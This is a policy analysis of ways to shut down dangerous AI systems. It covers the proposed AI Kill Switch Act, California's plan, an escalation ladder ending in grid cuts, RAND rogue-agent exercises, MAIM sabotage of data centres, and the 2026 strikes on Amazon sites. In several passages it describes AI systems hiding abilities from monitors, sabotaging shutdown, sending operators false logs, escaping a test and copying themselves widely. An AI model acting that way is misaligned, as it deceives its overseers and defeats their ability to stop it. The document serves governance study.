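On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Act would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

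Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. DHS would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action once a "covered incident" had occurred. This means any of the following:

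- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which the Act defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Anthropic may be paying $40 million a day, twice the higher fine, to rent Colossus 1 and part of its sister site. A company might therefore lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying and leaving that much hardware idle. DHS would also have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, although it could ask the Attorney General to go to court.

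An order under the Act would be technically easy to reverse because the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records. The company could restart the model after a false alarm, and investigators would still have the evidence. Getting permission to restart would be harder. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request fails if DHS does not answer within five days. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The Act sets no expiry date for orders and offers no compensation for mistaken ones, so officials would have little reason to hurry. If orders lapsed after a week unless DHS renewed them, officials would have to keep justifying the shutdown.

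The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the Act as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack, and its wording may not cover what happened. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the models broke out during a test. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could reply that the models were still trying to solve the test's problems. The prototype may also fall outside the Act, which applies to companies because of systems they offer to others, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

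The second example from Lieu's office is stronger. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. The office says the models' hacking abilities had forced the department to use an export law "awkwardly". The government could therefore already stop some models and reverse that decision, but with a power Congress had created for another purpose.

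Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law by early December.

### California's plan

California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to introduce one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures, have them independently verified, and obey any state order to shut down immediately in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

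According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), state officials would use this power only if a company refused to contain its own system. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, which could reveal a faulty switch before an emergency. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. California law now allows 15 days, as would the AI Kill Switch Act. Under a 15-day limit, a company that knew at once what had happened in the Hugging Face case could have waited until 26 July to report it, nearly two weeks after the attack ended.

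The recommendations need legislation, and California's lawmakers can propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### Six steps to cutting the power

Both plans rely on the company that runs the model. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University ask what officials could do if the company would not or could not help. They describe six escalating responses, with a power cut as the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly.

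| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Its developer, or the firm using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
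| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The steps on this ladder are all reversible, but the higher ones affect more people who have nothing to do with the danger and involve organisations that know less about the AI system.

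Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could make several steps of the six-step ladder fail together, which would make the ladder less safe than it looks. The system might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, break into the computers that would carry it out, or send its operators false reports to avoid suspicion. If each of the first five steps had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail in only about one in 400 emergencies. But if a single deception could defeat all five, they might all fail nearly 30% of the time.

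Cutting grid power is also a poor last resort because backup supplies can keep a data centre running, as they did in the two cases mentioned earlier. Somebody would have to go to the site and turn those off as well. But anyone with that much access could turn off the servers instead, which would be quicker and wouldn't cut off the neighbours' power.

If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is a court order against the data-centre operator, and obtaining one would add to the delay. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" to that process. They also think that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilisation. The obstacles therefore matter most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

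In their example, a medium-sized firm adapts a leading developer's model into an AI agent and sells it for cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many firms keep their servers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The developer cannot help because its licence gives it no control over the agent or the machines running it.

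A physical shutdown makes sense here because the agent depends on hardware that officials can identify. But it would work only if officials could detect the agent and obtain an order before it moved elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

The AI Kill Switch Act would help little in this example. The medium-sized firm would probably earn too little from the agent to come under the Act, the developer would have no means of carrying out an order, and the Act does not cover data-centre landlords. DHS could widen the definition of a covered company, but only before the emergency. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This is slightly unfair to the Act, which requires companies to have a working shutdown mechanism and lets DHS check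 that they have used it. But it is a fair criticism of the Act's reach, because the Act relies on the company that made the model being able to stop it.

### Narrow and broad shutdowns

A colocation data centre has many tenants, so cutting power to the whole building would shut down dozens of firms' computers because of one firm's conduct. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that every type of kill switch has narrow and broad versions. At the network level, engineers can block one internet address or break the connections between many. At the hardware level, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

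The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may be able to stop the attack by blocking the criminal's account or internet address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how anyone will check that it has worked. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders would have struggled to work out where the incident was coming from until OpenAI came forward.

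Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official, but the other two objections have some merit. An order to shut down "such technology" could cover one misbehaving copy of a model or every copy, including those that hospitals and businesses rely on. The definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include a system that acts against its operator's instructions in any "high-stakes context", which could describe an ordinary mistake by a hospital's scheduling software.

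A low threshold would be less of a problem if every order were narrow and short. In the earlier model, weak evidence justified a lock partly because the stoppage caused a loss of only 10. Stopping every copy of a widely used AI model might cause a loss of 100. With a possible harm of 1,000 and a 20% chance that the threat was real, the total expected loss would be 160 for the broad shutdown, 70 for the narrower lock and 200 for doing nothing. If the chance were only 10%, it would be 130 for the broad shutdown and 100 for doing nothing.

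### When officials cannot find the system

Officials can take narrow measures only if they know what to shut down. In RAND's exercise, players had to advise the president after an unexplained cyberattack. Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs the players doubted whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of connected machines such as robots, drones and water systems. The players wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, but had no list of them and no ready way to work with their manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the attacker had compromised the software. Many of the machines might come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would also have to cooperate.

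The choice described earlier, between moving against China and asking for its help, would also be hard to reverse. A government can mobilise troops and send them home without destroying anything, but it may not be able to restore China's trust in time to get that help.

When the players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they also became less patient and leaned towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In theory, expecting to learn more is a reason to wait and keep options open only when delay does little harm, and these players feared another attack within days. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, so the exercise is better evidence of the problems a government would face than of what it would do.

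The model of locking and destroying can show how much it matters that officials do not know the system's location. Suppose the threat has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, the system is running in one of several data centres, each with the costs used earlier, and officials can stop it only by acting against all of them. They will later learn whether the threat is real and, if so, which site is involved. The table gives the largest number of sites at which each measure still costs less than doing nothing.

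| Measure | Possible harm of 1,000 | Possible harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Locking every site | 13 | 157 |
| Destroying every site | 1 | 11 |

Locking can cover far more sites than destruction because officials can soon unlock the harmless ones. When the possible harm is 10,000, destruction does less overall harm than locking if officials know the exact site, and only slightly less if there are two candidates. With three or more, locking does less harm, despite its higher failure rate. Uncertainty about the location is therefore a strong reason to use reversible measures, provided the system is at one of the suspected sites. If there is an even chance that it is somewhere else, the limits for locking fall to 6 and 78.

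### A system that has spread across the world

Even a long list of suspected sites is of no use against a system with copies on ordinary computers in many countries. In the second half of RAND's exercise, the AI agents had spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. In a separate RAND study in November 2025, Michael Vermeer, who helped to write up the exercise, examined some extreme responses: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system. He concluded that existing tools might not be effective against a system that had spread so widely.

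The pulse would count as destruction, since it can damage electronics and power grids across a wide area. It could damage hospital computers as well as those running the rogue system, and some copies of that system might survive on shielded machines or outside the affected area. A nuclear-armed country might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

Specialised AI might stop a rogue system without breaking any machines, by finding and deleting its copies or competing with them for computing power. To reach every copy, it would have to spread almost as widely as its target, and its makers would then need a reliable way to remove it. If they couldn't remove it, they would have a second uncontrolled system to deal with.

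An internet shutdown is in theory the most reversible of Vermeer's options, because the cables and computers would remain intact, but it would be extremely hard to carry out. Colgan and colleagues warn that isolating even one facility means reaching many private companies, and that any missed path is a problem. A global shutdown would require operators to be just as thorough in every country, including those whose governments disagreed about the danger. Copies of the system could keep running on disconnected machines, and the shutdown would disrupt payments, medical services and the communications responders need to coordinate.

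Reconnecting the networks would not reverse deaths or business failures that occurred during the shutdown. Officials also would not know when it was safe to reconnect, since a single hidden copy could spread again, as in the case Gruetzemacher imagines. When nobody knows where the system is, even a measure that officials can undo at any time may often fail and do enormous harm while it lasts.

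## Sabotage and strikes on data centres

A shutdown order binds only people whom the government can punish for ignoring it. A government can stop a rival state's project only by persuading the rival to stop or by attacking the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A state that controlled superintelligence alone might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a strong reason to disable such a project before it finishes, and a state that expects this may decide not to start.

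Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, each side threatens to act first, while its rival is still building, instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

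The idea of bombing a data centre to stop AI is older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to destroy a violator's data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce an agreed rule, whereas under MAIM each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far.

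### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from espionage to wider hostilities. They do not rate the steps by how easily the victim could recover. The last two columns below add rough judgements of this, based on the earlier tests of reversibility.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the victim can restore, and how fast | Whether the victim can tell that the damage is limited |
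|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on staff messages, devices and buildings | Nothing breaks, but the victim can't take back what the spies learned | Rarely, because spies inside a network could also tamper with it |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, degrades training or makes chips fail more often | Training can resume within days of finding the fault, but finding it may take months | No, because the victim may not know there was an attack |
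| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code, or disrupts data centres and power plants | Code within days if backups exist; ruined equipment in months or years | Partly, because the outage is obvious but the attacker may still have access |
| Bombing | Hits data centres or the power plants that supply them | Buildings and chips in months or years | Partly, because the damage is visible but more bombs may follow |
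| Wider hostilities | Hits many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Years, if at all | No |

The steps become more provocative towards the bottom of the table, but they don't always become harder to undo. A developer with good backups might restore deleted code in an afternoon, while secret interference with training, a less provocative step, could waste months of work.

The last column matters because a government that mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war may respond as if it were at war. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step means, so that neither side misreads a cyberattack. This could work for open attacks but is less useful for covert ones, because the victim can't match an attack to one of the agreed steps if it doesn't know who carried it out or whether it happened at all.

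They also suggest building data centres far from cities, letting rivals inspect them, and setting up joint off-switches. A joint off-switch would stop the computing reversibly and spare both sides most of the steps of escalation. Unlike sabotage, it would need the rival's cooperation beforehand.

### Whether anyone would know where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state can move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

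Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the 2025 proposal does name a line, which it calls an intelligence recursion: AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own rather than helping human researchers. The proposal gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

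That line is clearly defined, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had been crossed, because a data centre uses much the same chips and power whether or not a human approves each experiment. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier lines if it turned out to be faster. Their reply therefore depends on inspections, which a rival can refuse.

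They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. The example suggests that vague threats can work. But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy against MAIM, since China would have to risk that response to sabotage an American AI project. If the threat of retaliation protects the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres.

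### Whether the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a more basic problem. A rival that gives in to the threat of an attack loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack itself, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

This objection is strongest if giving in means abandoning advanced AI altogether. But a rival that stopped short of a recursion would keep its data centres and the ordinary services they run, which bombs would destroy. Suppose these are worth 100 to the rival and the forbidden project would add another 100. The rival does better to stop if a strike has more than a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the project would add 900, that chance must be more than 90%.

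If the attack stops the project but leaves the chips intact, the rival loses little by trying, since it keeps its 100 either way and may gain the rest. A reversible measure can therefore stop a project but is a poor deterrent. Its advantage as a threat is that the rival is more likely to believe a government would carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less risky methods. Escalating steps against the rival would also show how determined it was. If it responded by hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, that would confirm its hostile intentions to other states.

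This last argument resembles the case for locking first and striking later, since a small step now may reveal whether a bigger one is necessary. But a harmless project that has been sabotaged also has good reason to harden its sites. Suppose a dangerous project would do so 90% of the time and a harmless one 80% of the time. If officials initially put the chance of danger at 20%, seeing the rival harden its sites should raise their estimate only to 22%.

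Wildeford and Delaney doubt that even a successful attack would achieve much, because the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a rival's stock of AI chips is tripling every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's stock in 2025, and an attack destroys 90% of it. If deliveries continue as planned, the stock returns to its size before the attack in about seven months. A year after the attack, the stock is at 70% of its planned level, and the rival is about four months behind schedule. After two years, the rival is about five weeks behind.

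The rival's government could also give the surviving chips to its leading project. If that project had used a tenth of the country's chips, the tenth that survived could replace all the chips it had lost, though they would be in smaller, scattered sites that are less suitable for training. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep bombing new sites or hit the factories that make the chips, and either would be much closer to a general war.

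### Whether it would start a war

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence. In their view, frightened states would attack even without MAIM, which would at least give them smaller steps to try first and a reason to accept inspections.

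That defence depends on what states would do without MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. If this is right, teaching governments to see large training runs as acts of war could create a danger that does not yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence from the premise that China would then resort to sabotage. A government could accept the first premise and still decide that attacking a nuclear power would be worse than disempowerment.

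Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that would make sabotage less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr combines resilience with restraint on both sides in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAIM, by contrast, works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would like rivals to agree not to fortify them.

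The disagreement directly affects the choice between locking and destroying. Resilient data centres give a rival less reason to strike first, but a strike against a real danger is also more likely to fail. A government that preferred resilience would need another way to stop a dangerous project, such as a lock that both sides accepted beforehand.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign against Iran. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

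The internet company Cloudflare reported that objects hit a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on 1 March and started a fire. The next day, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its sites there and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing close to it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon as describing structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* adds that cooling systems broke down.

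Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers whose backup plans relied on other zones in the same region had prepared for a fire or a power cut, but not for an attack that disabled two zones at once.

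404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 Amazon services went down. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call centre and sent customers with urgent business to its branches. That was little help to thousands of manual workers who depend on their phones to get their wages and send money home. Two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and food delivery app, also had outages.

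Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places. This would protect neighbours from explosions, but it would not have prevented this kind of harm, because customers would lose the same services wherever the building stood.

Amazon's account of the damage grew steadily worse:

- On 2 March it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A day later it reported progress at the UAE sites.
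- After further strikes, the last reported one in early April, it expected the return to normal operations in the UAE to take "several months".
- On 15 September it announced that some data was gone for good. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that this covered everything stored only in the Bahrain region and everything stored only in one of the three UAE zones.

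Amazon says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and still working to recover the other two zones there. It has given no date for reopening and promises its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) confirms the affected sites were still offline in mid-September.

Restoration has therefore taken more than six months, and in Bahrain it will take at least ten. Lack of money was not the main reason: *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. These repair times may overstate how long repairs have to take, since Iran hit Bahrain more than once and Amazon had reason to fear more strikes. Tom's Hardware noted that the threat of further strikes made it risky to begin repairs during the truce, and that a chip shortage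 could slow them further. A company might rebuild faster in a country at peace, or under a government that considered the project vital.

Attackers also can't choose in advance how reversible a strike will be. Kahn cites Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that knocking out some of the outdoor cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. A government might hope to spare the chips and data by striking only those units. But in the UAE and Bahrain, fire, water and failed cooling spread the damage beyond what the drones hit. Bahrain lost more data than the UAE, even though the first drone in Bahrain only landed nearby and the UAE took two direct hits.

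The sites Iran struck were general cloud sites used by banks, shops and many others, and Iran is not known to have been trying to stop an AI project. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and an Iranian news agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such sites in military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted that work.

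In April the Revolutionary Guard promised "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded at the time that no attack had taken place. The threat shows that states may target AI data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. So a country that lost one would have to guess whether the attacker wanted to stop a training run or win a war, and might not believe an assurance that the strike was limited.

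### Whether cyber sabotage is the reversible choice

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid bombing data centres. Some cyberattacks would be easy to recover from, such as one that crashed the software managing a cluster, but others could destroy hardware. In a passage on terrorism, the same proposal describes how hackers could switch many smart thermostats on and off together, causing power surges that burn out transformers. Transformers can take years to replace, longer than Amazon's repairs have taken so far. An attack on a data centre's power or cooling could ruin equipment in a similar way, much as the Stuxnet worm ruined Iranian centrifuges.

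Covert attacks on training are harder to classify as reversible or destructive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers or insiders could quietly corrupt the training data or the model's weights so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer may not suspect an attack. The attack damages no hardware, and the developer can in principle go back to a saved copy, but only if it knows that an attack happened and when it began. Suppose the attackers begin two months into a six-month run and the developer discovers this only at the end. It loses four months of training if it can date the attack and return to the last clean copy, but all six if it can't, because it then has no copy it can trust.

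Sabotage may also do more than delay a developer. Tampering meant to weaken a model might instead make it behave unpredictably, and a developer disappointed by the results might use more computing power or skip safety tests. An attacker worried about losing control of AI could then make that outcome more likely. This risk is speculative, but it does not arise when officials refuse a licence.

The ladder also includes the theft of model weights under covert sabotage. Theft does no damage to the victim's copy, and it narrows the gap between the two states, which may make the thief feel safer. But nobody can reverse it, because the victim can't verify that the thief has deleted every copy. If the model is dangerous, it could now escape from two places.

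A cyberattack also differs from a lock in that the victim usually has to undo it, even if the attacker discovers that it made a mistake. The attacker could help by explaining what it did, but it would then reveal its methods and admit responsibility, and the victim might not believe the explanation. Learning that the alarm was false may therefore be of little use to the attacker, even if the repair is cheap.

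A cyberattack would come closer to a lock if the attacker encrypted the project's files, as criminals do in ransomware attacks, and handed over the key once the danger had passed. The victim could restore the files from backups unless the attacker reached those too, and if the key failed, the files would be lost. The attack could also bring retaliation, which counts towards E in the earlier model. Cyber sabotage avoids some of the harm of bombing, but officials should not assume that it has the quasi-option value of a lock.

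### When the weights are somewhere else

Bombing may also fail to stop a project even if it flattens the building, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied elsewhere. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under half an hour. The data needed to resume an unfinished training run may be several times larger, but copying it would still take only hours.

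Most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Haranas. The permanent losses affected data that existed only at the damaged sites. An AI developer that had spent months and a fortune on a model would be careless to keep it in one place, and a government expecting a strike would probably insist on several copies.

How much a strike achieves therefore depends on what the project still needs. A project in the middle of a training run needs another large cluster, which may be hard to find, so a strike might delay the run for months even if the weights survived. Amazon's customers could find replacement servers more easily, since most ordinary cloud work can run on whatever servers are free. A finished model needs far fewer chips, so a strike would stop it only if the owner had nowhere else to run it. The researchers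 and their methods would also survive unless they were in the building.

In the earlier model, destruction failed to stop a real threat 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the lock. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the owner can carry on from a copy at another site. Destroying one site then fails 52.5% of the time. Locking only one site would have the same weakness. But a government that could refuse licences to all of the owner's chips would also stop the copy, provided the copy ran on chips with the lock, and the lock's failure rate would stay at 20%. If the chance that a copy can take over exceeds about 16%, the lock is less likely to fail than a strike on one site, and is the better choice however great the possible harm.

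Bombing every site that might hold a copy of the two-terabyte file would restore some of the advantage of destruction, but each new target would add to the deaths and the risk of war. There could be very many targets, because a pocket-sized drive can hold the file.

Covert sabotage may have an advantage, because if attackers corrupt the weights and nobody notices, the developer will copy the corrupted file into its backups. Older backups would still be clean, so the developer could lose several months of work but probably not the whole project.

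An attacker cannot confirm from outside that every copy is gone. Satellites can show a collapsed roof, but only people with access to the owner's computers and staff could search for remaining copies, and even they might miss one.

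## Nuclear programmes that were sealed, sabotaged and bombed

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Governments have sealed, sabotaged and bombed several of these. Iran is the most useful case because its programme went through all three, although its abilities and politics changed a great deal over that time.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs need. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it. Turning the uranium into a weapon takes longer. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020)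 compares the calculation to a set of sliders. More uranium, higher enrichment, and more or better centrifuges all shorten the breakout time, so a deal can loosen one limit if it tightens another.

Any restriction has a breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the restriction needs to regain the forbidden capability. Breakout time is closely related to restoration time, because stored machines that can be running again a month after a false alarm can also be running a month after their owner breaks an agreement.

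### Stuxnet

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes the Stuxnet worm, which targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, as mainly the work of the United States and Israel. President George W. Bush reportedly wanted an alternative to both backing an Israeli air strike and relying on talks.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the worm took over the equipment that sets the centrifuges' speed. For 15 minutes, it drove them towards the speed at which their aluminium rotors would fly apart. About 27 days later, it ordered them to slow almost to a standstill for 50 minutes, and then the cycle began again. The operators saw old readings that looked normal, and according to Aanonsen the plant's managers blamed human error.

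Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that up to 10% could fail in an ordinary year. The Stuxnet worm therefore broke roughly as many centrifuges as the plant might have lost in a year anyway. The plant's designers had also planned for broken centrifuges to be replaced quickly.

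Inspectors could see the damage because they had cameras at the plant's doors. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that the cameras recorded 900 to 1,000 broken machines leaving over about six months and hundreds of new ones arriving. One diplomat said the Iranians were determined that the IAEA's reports would show no drop in production, and output of enriched uranium in fact rose during the attack. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. A growing stock shortens the breakout time, so Stuxnet can at most have slowed that process.

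In a later analysis quoted by Dawn, Albright and colleagues still called the effect significant because the attack delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of centrifuges. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of any impact is circumstantial and that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Inspectors never established why the centrifuges had failed. Iran kept letting inspectors into Natanz, but according to several of the scholars Aanonsen reviews, it also made developing its own cyber weapons a priority.

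### The 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran had nearly 20,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, and cut them to about 6,100. It also got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These limits raised the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from about three months to about a year.

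Under the terms in *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran moved most of its surplus centrifuges to a hall at Natanz, along with pipes and control equipment, and did not have to destroy them. The IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could take one out only to replace a broken machine of the same type, and only after inspectors had confirmed the failure. This was a lock in the sense used here, since the machines could not run but remained intact.

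The deal also included some destruction. Iran had to disable one group of centrifuges by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. It was also close to finishing a reactor at Arak that would have produced plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete, and in return the other parties would help it rebuild the reactor to a design that produced very little plutonium. Iran kept the fuel it had made for the old design, under monitoring, and would convert or exchange it only once the new reactor was running, which gave Iran some protection in case the promised help never came.

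President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. The Irish Times' *How long would it take Iran to build a nuclear bomb?* reported that year that reassembling the stored centrifuges could cut the breakout time to about three months, the same as before the deal. Iran moved more gradually, beginning to break the limits in 2019. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in April 2021 it reached 60% enrichment. USIP's *JCPOA Five Years Later* quotes the analyst Naysan Rafati's estimate that these steps eventually cut the breakout time to less than two weeks.

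Iran was much closer to a bomb than it had been before the deal, and the stored machines were only part of the reason. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* points to the production of uranium enriched to 60% and the wider use of advanced centrifuges. Iran could ship out the uranium and remove the centrifuges again, but it would keep what it had learned. Iran International's *US Officials* reported in 2022 that even a restored deal would give less than 12 months' warning.

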